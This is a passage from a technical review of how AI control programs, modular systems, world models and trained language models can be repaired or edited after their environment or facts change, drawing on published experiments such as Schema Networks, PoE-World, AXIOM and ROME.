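Some of the agent's revisions changed a single threshold. One program for a simulated two-legged walker kept falling because the body moved ahead of the supporting foot. The agent lowered a forward-speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, so that the leg extended faster at low speed and the walker could switch legs sooner. In the run the researchers show, the walker then stayed upright until the time limit. In a maze task, the agent replaced a rule's condition. The old condition delayed a turn until the vertical speed fell below 1.10, and the new one checked whether the moving point could stop before hitting the wall. From one recorded starting position,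 this cut the time to the goal from 167 steps to 99.

It is unclear how much of this success came from reading the source code. When the agent had only task descriptions and feedback from its attempts, it still reached 100% on all four grid worlds. Across 16 tasks, access to the code raised the average score on eight, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. The code helped more when the agent could not make its own attempts. In a simulated kitchen, where the recorded data contained few complete successes, access to the code raised the score from 41 to 96.

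The agent may also have seen solutions to some of these StarCraft battles and grid worlds in training. *EliteTable* (2026), which uses a similar method to revise control programs, warns that its own test tasks are well known and that the language model may have seen solutions to them in training. A task that isn't public, such as running a company's own warehouse, would be a harder test.

### One revision without a trial run

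Zhang and colleagues then changed the environments and let the agent revise each program once. The agent received the old program, the source code and a description of the new setting. It could check the new program's syntax, but it could not run the environment, see scores or call the program on made-up inputs. The table gives the success rate on changed layouts and maps, averaged over three programs. The original grid world was an 8×8 room with moving obstacles, and the original battle was eight marines against nine.

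| New setting | Old program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 room | 83.67% | 100% |
| 6×6 room, random starting positions | 15.33% | 100% |
| 5×5 room, random starting positions | 18.67% | 100% |
| 10 marines against 11 | Could not run | 94.33% |
| 5 marines against 6 | Could not run | 13.67% |
| 27 marines against 30 | Could not run | 0% |

The grid-world repairs used no new experience and left no failures afterwards, which is about as good as a repair can be. The battles show two problems. The first is that the old programs could not run, because they read data about each unit from fixed positions in the input, and those positions move when the number of units changes. A standard network would have the same problem, since it also takes a fixed number of inputs. The agent could fix this by reading the code. The second problem is that tactics that work for 8 marines may fail for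 5 or 27, and good tactics are harder to identify from source code than the input format is. Zhang and colleagues tested no networks on these new layouts and maps, so the table can't show whether retraining would have done better.

The programs were also compared with networks trained by QMIX, a reinforcement-learning method for teams, when the distance units could see was changed. Stalkers, which shoot, and Zealots, which fight at close range, are two other kinds of StarCraft unit.

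| Battle | Sight | Old program | After one revision | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 9 | 9 (original) | 85.33% | – | 94.79% |
| | 5 | 4.00% | 1.67% | 95.33% |
| | 15 | 97.67% | 71.33% | 96.67% |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 9 (original) | 100% | – | 69.79% |
| | 5 | 93.33% | 96.33% | 83.67% |
| | 15 | 100% | 100% | 66.00% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 9 (original) | 100% | – | 6.25% |
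| | 5 | 5.67% | 34.00% | 31.00% |
| | 15 | 100% | 100% | 21.67% |

In the marine battle with short sight, the network won almost every time and the program almost never. How to interpret this depends on whether the researchers trained new networks for each sight range. According to the appendix, they did so in a separate experiment with different rewards, but it doesn't say whether they did for sight. The scores suggest that they did. In the battle of Stalkers and Zealots with short sight, the three networks won 31% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 53.69, which is possible only if one won 93% and the other two won nothing. At the original range, the mean and standard deviation imply that no network won more than 12.5%, and the same network is unlikely to have improved that much by seeing less.

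If so, the 95.33% was achieved with about two million steps of fresh training, and the 1.67% by an agent without any trial. The comparison would then be weak evidence about which policy was more robust if left unchanged, though it does show that retraining solved a problem that one careful reading of the code did not.

QMIX was also a weak baseline elsewhere. It won only 6.25% of the original battles with Stalkers and Zealots on both sides, so outperforming it there after a change proves little. In the grid worlds, the comparison method was DQN, which even in the original tasks never succeeded at the locked door and succeeded in only 1.33% of attempts at the four rooms. The marine battle is one of the few cases where the network had clearly learned the task, and the program performed worse than the network there.

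The program that Zhang and colleagues print for this battle has one likely fault. It lets each marine target only the enemies it can see, and otherwise keeps the marine walking. Marines can shoot at a distance of 6 but can now see only to 5. The program also receives a list of permitted actions, which still includes firing at an enemy 5.5 units away, but it ignores that option and the marine walks closer. An added rule could make the marine fire at any permitted target. This may not be the main fault, since the agent's own revisions made matters slightly worse, but someone could test the rule in minutes, and nobody could find an equivalent fix by reading the weights of a QMIX network.

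The ban on trial runs also explains why a bad revision could survive. The old programs needed no repair for the marine battles with longer sight. Playing 100 battles with each version would have shown that the revision was worse, and would have taken at most 24,000 steps. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), by contrast, an agent adapts a robot by rewriting its movement programs while the language model's weights stay fixed, and it keeps a new version only if that version passes validation. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) gives coding agents a fixed number of trial episodes and lets them decide when to use them, which is closer to how an engineer would work.

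### Precise control, wrong descriptions and cost

Programs are weakest on tasks that need precise continuous movement. On recorded data from simulated walking robots, the programs of Zhang and colleagues averaged 59.9 points, against 80.6 for the best neural method. On tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4, against 34.8 for a network that only imitated the recorded moves. Even with trial runs, the agent needed about 530,000 steps to reach the target score for the two-legged walker. PPO needed about 630,000, so the usual reduction in training steps nearly disappeared.

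Programs for such tasks may also stop being readable in any useful sense. For a one-legged hopping robot, the agent wrote two programs that choose each movement by comparing the current situation with tens of thousands of recorded ones. The programs contain no neural network, but they have no threshold that someone could adjust to make the robot land more softly. They scored 45.8 and 12.5, and differed mainly in which recordings the agent had selected as examples. For another walking robot, the agent chose a program because it predicted good recorded movements more accurately than a simpler version did. When this program was tested, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 attempts.

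A program based on a description of the environment also depends on that description being right. The source code for the four-room world guarantees that each inner wall has exactly one opening. The agent's program uses this rule. Once it finds an opening, it marks the rest of that wall as solid without looking, which shortened the average route from 34.4 moves to 28.4. If a wall had a second opening, the program would treat the unseen one as solid. An engineer could find and delete that assumption, but only after noticing that the environment had changed. Many real environments have no source code, so an agent has to write its own model from experience, as Tycho does for puzzle games, and errors in that model can carry over to the policy.

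Zhang and colleagues estimate the coding agent's cost from the amount of text it processed. Writing and testing a program cost an average of $0.91 for a grid world, $13.93 for a walking or landing task and $17.13 for a StarCraft battle. They do not give a separate figure for the single revisions. At these prices, an owner whose grid-world program fails after a change could also have the agent write and test a new one from scratch. This would avoid carrying over old assumptions, but the owner would have to test all the old cases again.

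## Systems split into parts that can be replaced separately

Writing a new program after every small change throws away rules that were still correct. A modular system should avoid this waste, but how much work it saves depends on how it is divided. Only one part needs an update if the change affects only what that part represents, but the division saves no work if the change affects what every part represents.

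### Changes that affect one mechanism

Research on cause and effect offers an argument about where to put the boundaries. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat data as the product of separate mechanisms, each of which determines one quantity from its direct causes. One of their examples is the altitude $A$ and the average temperature $T$ of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature and temperature does not affect altitude, but a model can divide the two quantities in either direction:

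$$P(A,T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) = P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$$

Here $P(A)$ is the share of stations at each altitude, and $P(T \mid A)$ is the probability of each temperature at a given altitude. Both versions can fit the Austrian stations equally well. Swiss stations stand at different altitudes, so $P(A)$ changes in Switzerland. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries, so $P(T \mid A)$ should hardly change. In the reversed version, both parts change.

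With more quantities, the causal split has one factor for each:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \text{direct causes of } X_i)$$

Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small changes in the data usually affect only some of the factors in a causal split, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In a split that ignores causes, a change to one mechanism can affect most or all of the factors. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that engineers with a causal split need to adapt only parts of a model after a shift, while those without one have to fine-tune all of it.

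The hypothesis is plausible as a description of what usually happens, but there may be exceptions. A warehouse robot moved to a new building may encounter different lighting and floors, and people with different habits, all at once, even though a person would consider the change small.

### Counting the numbers that need updating

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) worked out how much a correct split can save in the simplest case, where $A$ causes $B$ and only the distribution of $A$ changes. In their example, $A$ is rain and $B$ is an open umbrella. The figures below are invented and describe a place where rain becomes three times as common.

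| Split | Number in the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, then umbrella | Chance of rain | 20% | 60% |
| | Chance of an umbrella if it rains | 90% | 90% |
| | Chance of an umbrella if it is dry | 10% | 10% |
| Umbrella, then rain | Chance of an umbrella | 26% | 58% |
| | Chance of rain if there is an umbrella | 69% | 93% |
| | Chance of rain if there is none | 3% | 14% |

Both models have three numbers and made the same predictions before the change. After the change, the correct split needs one new number and the reversed split needs three.

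If $A$ and $B$ can each take $N$ values, a list of probabilities for $A$ has $N-1$ free numbers, because the last one follows from the rest. The table for $B$ has $N$ such lists, one for each value of $A$, so the whole model has

$$(N-1) + N(N-1) = N^2-1$$

numbers. The reversed model has just as many. When only $P(A)$ changes, the correct model updates $N-1$ of them. The reversed model must update all $N^2-1$, because by Bayes' rule each entry in its table depends on $P(A)$:

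$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

For $N=10$ that is 9 numbers against 99.

Bengio and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations with ten values for each quantity. Each time, they changed $P(A)$ and let both models learn from new examples. The correct model adapted faster, and the gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough examples, the two models fitted the new data equally well. A good split therefore helps most when examples from the new situation are scarce.

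The saving also depends on which mechanism changes. If people become less inclined to carry umbrellas, $P(B \mid A)$ changes, and the correct model may have to update 90 of its 99 numbers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would be smaller in that case.

A model with cause and effect reversed can sometimes adapt faster than the correct one. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) points out that the speed of standard training depends on how far the parameters have to move, not just on how many have to. It proves that when the cause changes, the squared distance is at least $N$ times as large for the reversed model as for the correct one. But for some changes that make the effect independent of its cause, as if people opened umbrellas at random, the reversed model starts closer to its new values. Simulations with 20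 values tested this kind of change on data generated in two ways. Under the first, the reversed model adapted faster, though the correct model was still faster over an even mixture of changes to causes and effects. Under the second, neither model had a clear advantage after changes that made the effect independent.

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to systems of 10 or 20 quantities, with a small neural network to predict each one. The models used the same networks and differed mainly in which inputs each network received. In the causal model, each network received only the direct causes of its quantity, while in one alternative it received all the other quantities. When data were limited, the causal model predicted better after a change, both before any adaptation and after a little. The benefit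 was larger when each quantity had few direct causes.

A network that receives all the inputs may infer a quantity from its effects. This works until something else controls those effects. The Pong shortcut works the same way, because the height of the opponent's paddle depends on the height of the ball.

These experiments used simulated data, and the researchers supplied the causal quantities. To update only the affected network, a program also had to be told which one it was or predict it. An engineer with a camera and a failing robot has no list of causal quantities and isn't told which mechanism has changed.

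### Planning with a world model

Separate parts are particularly useful in a world model, a representation of how the environment responds to actions. A policy combines knowledge of the environment with the goal, so a change to either can make its choices wrong almost everywhere. An agent with a world model can keep them apart. One function $T$ predicts the next situation and another, $R$, predicts the reward, and a planner searches for the actions with the highest total:

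$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t,a_t)$$

In the game with the plus sign, suppose crosses now subtract a point and circles add one. A trained policy would keep heading for the crosses. With a world model, someone swaps two numbers in $R$, and the planner finds new routes using the same movement rules. If the objects instead start drifting left, the rule for their motion in $T$ has to change but $R$ does not.

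The planner itself needs no retraining because it searches again using the current rules. But it needs time to search before each move, whereas a policy computes its answer directly.

### Schema Networks

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, gave an early demonstration with the game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Their system, built at the company Vicarious AI, learns many small rules called schemas. Each schema predicts that some property of an object will hold at the next moment if all of the schema's conditions hold now. Several schemas can predict the same property, and one active schema is enough:

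$$\text{property holds next} = \phi_1 \lor \phi_2 \lor \cdots, \qquad \phi_k = \text{condition}_1 \land \text{condition}_2 \land \cdots$$

Each possible cause has its own schema, so the planner can start from a desired reward and work backwards to the actions that would produce it.

The researchers trained Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout, then tested them on altered versions without retraining. For comparison, they trained A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time, on 200,000 frames of the standard game. One A3C agent saw only the image, and another also received information about the objects. The table gives average scores.

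| Change | Schema Networks | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −0.1 | −39.4 | −17.5 |

Schema Networks scored 36.3 on the standard game, so neither the higher paddle nor the wall lowered their score much. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the table shows that A3C played the altered games badly but not how much the changes lowered its score. They gave A3C one advantage by averaging only its best two runs out of five, while averaging all five for Schema Networks.

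All four alterations move or add objects and leave the rules of motion unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can reuse correct rules in a new layout. It doesn't test whether someone could replace a rule that had become wrong.

The researchers also compared Schema Networks with Progressive Networks, a modular method that freezes the network for an old task and trains a new one beside it, with connections between the two. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, the Progressive Networks still needed considerable training on the version with the wall. Schema Networks gained nothing from the extra frames because they already had the right rules. Freezing old modules prevents forgetting, but it doesn't supply the behaviour required for the new task, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

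Schema Networks had important limits. They needed a separate vision system to supply the objects, and the games had no randomness. The learning method could not handle contradictory observations, such as the same situation followed by two different outcomes, so the researchers removed these from the data first.

### World models written as code

A language model can write the rules as an ordinary program. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a Python program to explain its experience so far. WorldCoder has to infer the rules from its own actions, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their coding agent the environment's source code. The program must fit past observations and be optimistic about the reward the agent can achieve. This optimism gives the planner a goal before the agent has found any reward, and a failed attempt shows where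 the program is wrong.

Tang and colleagues report that in grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computing than agents that call a language model as they act. It could also transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing its code. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that WorldCoder saves computing because, once the code exists, the planner runs it without calling the language model.

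*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, describes such models as interpretable, composable and verifiable. These properties make errors possible to find but don't prevent them. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried WorldCoder on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder wrote a program of fewer than 100 lines that let the player fly freely around the map and included a shooting ability that the real game doesn't have.

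Their own system, PoE-World, divides the job among hundreds of small programs, or experts. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player two pixels to the left. Each expert $p_i$ gives probabilities for what happens next, and the system multiplies them together, with a weight $\theta_i$ for how much each expert counts:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

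Suppose the player presses left beside a wall, and the only possible outcomes are moving and staying put. The movement expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and has a weight of 1. The wall expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9 and has a weight of 2. The products are $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$ for moving and $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$ for staying, so the system predicts with 90% confidence that the player will stay. If a new level lets players walk through walls, someone can delete the wall expert without changing the rule about skulls, and the prediction becomes 90% for moving.

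A language model writes the experts from short stretches of play, an optimiser fits their weights, and the system discards any expert whose weight is too low. The system repeats these steps as new observations arrive. It can therefore remove a bad rule without rewriting the rest, which is harder with WorldCoder's single program.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues started each model from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames of the original game. They tested it on that game and on an altered version. Altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and altered Montezuma has a different map with more skulls and ladders. The Pong scores are final margins, and a score of 100 in Montezuma means the player reached the key.

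| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World scored only 1.4 points lower in altered Pong than in the original, but it lost badly in both versions. PPO with 20 million steps played both much better. PPO seems to have trained on each version separately, so its lower score in altered Pong is not clear evidence of fragility. In Montezuma, only PoE-World reached the key, but it was not reliable. In a separate test, its planner succeeded in 5 of 9 tries on the original map and 4 of 9 on the altered one.

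Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe the results on altered games as zero-shot, meaning without further training. However, the agents could train for up to 3,000 steps before evaluation, and it is unclear whether any of that training was in the altered games. Either way, 3,000 steps is small compared with the more than one million PPO needed to overtake PoE-World in Pong.

The Montezuma model has over 4,000 lines of code. Each expert in it is easy to read, but the prediction comes from a weighted product of many experts. To know what deleting one will do, someone has to find the others that cover the same situation, or run the model without it.

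The same world model can also reduce the number of real-game steps needed to retrain an opaque policy. A PPO policy trained first in PoE-World's model of the game and then in the real game needed 200,000 real steps to do better than random play, compared with a million for one trained only in the real game. An engineer could in principle correct one rule and then retrain the policy in the corrected simulation, though nobody in this study tried it.

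### AXIOM and a change of colours

*AXIOM* (2025) includes a test of an edit to one part of a readable world model after a change. AXIOM is a game-playing agent that learns from images without a neural network. It has four parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Slot model | Groups pixels into objects with a position, colour and size |
| Identity model | Sorts the objects into types by colour and shape |
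| Transition model | Holds a shared collection of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing |
| Recurrent model | Predicts an object's next motion and the reward from its type, the action and nearby objects |

The researchers compared AXIOM with two opaque agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games with 10,000 steps each. AXIOM collected the most reward in six games, tied for the best result in two, and did worse than both opaque agents in the other two. It has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Its updates are fast, but planning takes between a quarter and half a second per step on a powerful graphics processor, which is slow for a video game.

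After 5,000 steps, the researchers changed either the shapes of the objects or all the colours, including the background. Changing the shapes had little effect on AXIOM's performance because the identity model still matched the objects to their old types, but changing the colours often reduced its rewards. In Explode, where the player catches falling bombs in a bucket, the identity model created new types for the recoloured player and bomb, and it classified the recoloured bomber as the old player. AXIOM then had to relearn how the objects it treated as new behave, and its performance recovered.

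The researchers also tried an edit that avoided the relearning. It changed one step in one part of the model and needed no new data. Because they knew where the colour values were in the model, they could remove colour from the step that assigns types, so that types depended only on shape. The recoloured objects kept their old types, so everything AXIOM had learned about their motion and rewards still applied. In Explode and some other games, the colour change then had no visible effect on performance.

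It did not help where objects of different types had the same shape. In Fruits, for example, the fruit to catch and the rocks to avoid were indistinguishable without colour. The researchers also knew that they had changed the colours, so this tested only the repair, not finding the fault.

AXIOM's performance did not clearly suffer less than that of the opaque agents, DreamerV3 and BBF, both of which coped with new shapes. After a change of colours, DreamerV3's performance sometimes fell and then recovered, much as AXIOM's did, while BBF seemed unaffected. The researchers suggest that BBF had not yet settled on a way of playing when the colours changed, which is likely in at least some games. In Hunt, BBF collected a total reward of 4 over the full 10,000 steps, against AXIOM's 206, so it had little performance to lose.

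### Dividing neural networks

Parts can also be ordinary neural networks. In 2020, Pan and Rajan showed that a program could split a trained classifier into one module per class, such as one for each handwritten digit. Their laboratory's overview, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), reports that these modules could be reused and swapped without retraining and matched the original network's accuracy. Papers at the ICSE software-engineering conference in 2022 and 2023 extended the method to convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. In the recurrent work, adding a module could give a translation model another language.

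A system with one module per class handles some changes better than others. If a factory replaces one of its products, an engineer could swap the module for that product. If it replaces the camera, every product may look different, and every module may need an update. Under the causal argument, the camera's effects would have their own module, but splitting a system by class does not create one.

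FlexOlmo, a language model that the research institute Ai2 introduced in 2025, combines separately trained parts. People can add or remove a part without retraining them all together. This suits changes to the data the model should use. If an organisation withdraws its documents and only one part was trained on them, the operator can leave that part out. As with a LoRA update, this restores the model as it was before the part was added. Removing one part does not fix a fault in the shared network or in several parts at once.

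Neither approach makes the modules readable. An engineer can learn what a module contributes by comparing the system's behaviour with and without it, but this comparison doesn't show how the module works or which of its weights to change. A replaceable neural module may reduce retraining even if nobody understands it, as long as a test can identify the module at fault and there is data to train a new one.

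### Modules that do not specialise

Designers of modular networks often build several modules and a mechanism that sets how much each contributes, then train everything together in the hope that each module will take on a distinct job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether this happens by training about 20,000 models on artificial tasks whose correct division into jobs they knew.

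In the simplest of these tasks, each example consists of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ for the rule that applies. Each rule combines the inputs with different constants:

$$y = \alpha_c\,x_1 + \beta_c\,x_2$$

The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as its task had rules, so each rule could have its own module. The researchers compared four designs. The first was a single network. The second was a standard modular network, which could use all the information in the example to choose its modules. The third could use only the rule's label to choose, which excluded distracting information. In the fourth, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

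The networks with assigned modules did best in most comparisons, including tests on data unlike the training data, and they also learned faster. Their advantage grew from slight to large as the number of rules increased. The standard modular networks beat the single network only by a small margin, because their modules specialised poorly. Some modules were rarely active while others handled several rules, and this worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules by the rule's label alone helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

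Poor specialisation undermines local repair. A modular network's output is a weighted sum of its modules' outputs:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m\,\hat{y}_m$$

Suppose rule 1 draws 70% of its answer from module A and 30% from module B, while rule 2 does the opposite. The environment changes so that the right answer under rule 1 is higher by 1. An engineer who retrains only module A has to raise its output by $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. If the module's output rises equally under both rules, the answer under rule 2 rises by $0.3 \times 1.43 \approx 0.43$, although rule 2 has not changed. If each rule had its own module, the answer under rule 2 would stay the same.

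Mittal and colleagues did not replace or retrain individual modules after a change, so the size of such side effects in their networks is unknown. Their tasks were also much simpler than real ones, but that makes the result more worrying, because training failed to find the right division even when the division was simple, the network had exactly enough modules, and new training data were unlimited. In a real task, nobody knows the right division, so designers can't assign it by hand. A diagram showing separate modules is therefore weak evidence that a change will stay within one module.

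### When a replaced part changes its outputs

Even when the boundary between two parts is well placed, replacing one of them can cause trouble if they have adapted to each other. Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera module that estimates distances and a braking module that decides when to stop. The camera module underestimates every distance by 20%. The engineers trained the braking module on these estimates, so it learned to brake when an obstacle appears to be 8 metres away but is really 10 metres away. If they then install a camera module that measures correctly, the robot will brake 8 metres from the obstacle instead of 10, so the more accurate camera makes the robot more dangerous. Sculley and colleagues warned of the same effect when a team corrects a badly calibrated input.

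If the braking module is a readable rule, someone can change the 8 to a 10. If it is an opaque network, the engineers can retrain it on the new reports or place a small converter $h$ between the modules. When $g$ is the old camera module, $g'$ the new one and $f$ the braking module, the converter should satisfy

$$h(g'(x)) \approx g(x), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad f(h(g'(x))) \approx f(g(x))$$

Here $h$ only has to multiply by 0.8. That restores the old braking distance, but it also keeps the rest of the system from using the better measurements. The conversion is harder when neural modules exchange long lists of unnamed numbers, and the converter may then need its own training.

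Training each part on true values instead of another part's output reduces this problem. Koh and colleagues trained one of their concept models this way. When the concept detector becomes more accurate, the inputs to the decision part are then closer to the true values it was trained on. But this training requires labels for everything that passes between the parts.

Some changes require the parts of a system to receive a new kind of information. Piriyakulkij and colleagues give the example of a variable for how long a player has been falling, which matters if long falls are fatal. If all the experts shared one summary of the situation, adding this variable would change every expert's inputs and outputs, so all of them would need an update. PoE-World avoids this by giving each expert the full history of the game. An expert on fatal falls can work out from the history how long the player has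 been falling, and the other experts can ignore that information.

*Code World Model* (2026) separates the rules of a simulated world from its appearance. A coding agent keeps the rules in a program, and a learned video model turns the program's state into pictures. A new rule can go into the code without retraining the video model, provided that the video model can draw the result. If the rule introduces an object that the video model draws badly, the video model has to change too.

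*Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) proposes managing such boundaries the way software engineers manage connections between programs. Each connection would have a written specification of what may pass through it, a numbered version of its rules, and a record of every check. After a change, engineers would test the affected part and the connections next to it instead of the whole system. For learned parts, the specification could also cover statistical properties, such as the required accuracy of their estimates.

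This is a design proposal without an experiment, and its benefit would depend on what the specifications contain. Both camera modules' reports would satisfy a rule that distances must lie between 0 and 100 metres. To detect the difference, the engineers would need to check both modules' reports against measured distances, including those from the old module, because the braking module had adapted to it.

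## Editing located parts of a trained network

Most networks in use have no named concepts, written rules or planned boundaries between their parts. Researchers have tried to edit such networks after training by finding the weights or internal signals behind one behaviour, changing only those, and then checking whether anything else has changed. If this worked reliably, engineers could repair an opaque model as locally as a readable one, without building it differently.

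Much of this work concerns facts in language models, because a fact is easy to state and its replacement is easy to test.

### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one example, the edited model places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

The researchers first use a procedure called causal tracing to try to find where the model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They run the model normally on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal signals. Then they run it again with random noise added to the tower's name, so that "Seattle" becomes unlikely. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one of the recorded signals. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that signal carried information about the city.

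The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single signal in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately.

Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix $W$ in that part as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is a list of numbers representing the subject, and the value $Wk$ is what the layer returns for it. To make an edit, they need a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris". They get the key by averaging the signals from short random texts that end in the tower's name. For the value, an optimiser searches for an output that makes "Paris" likely, with a penalty for changing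 how the model continues "Space Needle is a". One calculation then changes the weights:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys commonly use. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

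As in ordinary training, the side effect depends on how much the two inputs overlap, but $C$ gives less weight to overlap in common directions. Suppose that keys have two numbers, one that is high for every tower and one specific to the Space Needle. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and another tower's is (1, 0). Without $C$, the other tower would receive half of the change. Because the first number is so common, $C$ might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the other tower would then receive a tenth of the change.

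The update has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, but it is computed from a single fact instead of a set of training examples. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with thousands of false statements. The middle two columns below show how often the new answer became more probable than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

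| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to paraphrases while leaving facts about similar subjects nearly intact. But an edit passes this test if "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle", even if the model would generate something else.

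Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not for maintaining them. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer would need a separate edit.

### Facts that should change, and facts that should not

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts. For example, when a footballer changes clubs, his league and country of residence may change too. They counted only successful edits and asked only questions that relied on facts the model could already recall. The editing methods still averaged just 38% to 66% on these questions, depending on the model.

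Edits almost always carried over to another name for the same person, but much less often to the logical consequences of the edited fact. With ROME on the model GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

Edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is, yet GPT-2 answered only 37.6% of such questions correctly after ROME edits. The formula suggests that this happens because the key represents the subject and not the question, so the layer returns the new value whether someone asks for the Space Needle's city, height or architect. The penalty in the search for $v_*$ protects only the general description of the tower. Meng and colleagues looked for side effects on other subjects, which would not reveal this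 problem.

Later methods may share this weakness. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they improve the update rule or spread the update over several layers, but still read a representation of the subject and predict the answer that follows it. One of them, MEMIT, scored 39.1% on questions such as those about Prince's mother, barely better than ROME.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. In tests with randomly chosen facts on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, this scored 82.5% on average, against 48.7% for ROME. It also preserved more of the subject's other facts, 69.6% against 38.9%. A retrieval system could add the new fact to the prompt whenever it is relevant.

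ROME's accuracy on these questions rose with model size, and the largest model Cohen and colleagues edited had 20 billion weights. Edits to today's much larger models might therefore spread better to related facts, though the prompt would probably work better on them too.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Causal tracing is supposed to show where to edit a network. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the layers that tracing had identified. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly.

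Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still overwrite them from layer 6.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from the last layer, leaving little for the tracing results to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other measures of success, other editing methods and other models. When they designed an editing task to match tracing as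 closely as possible, the two were related, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

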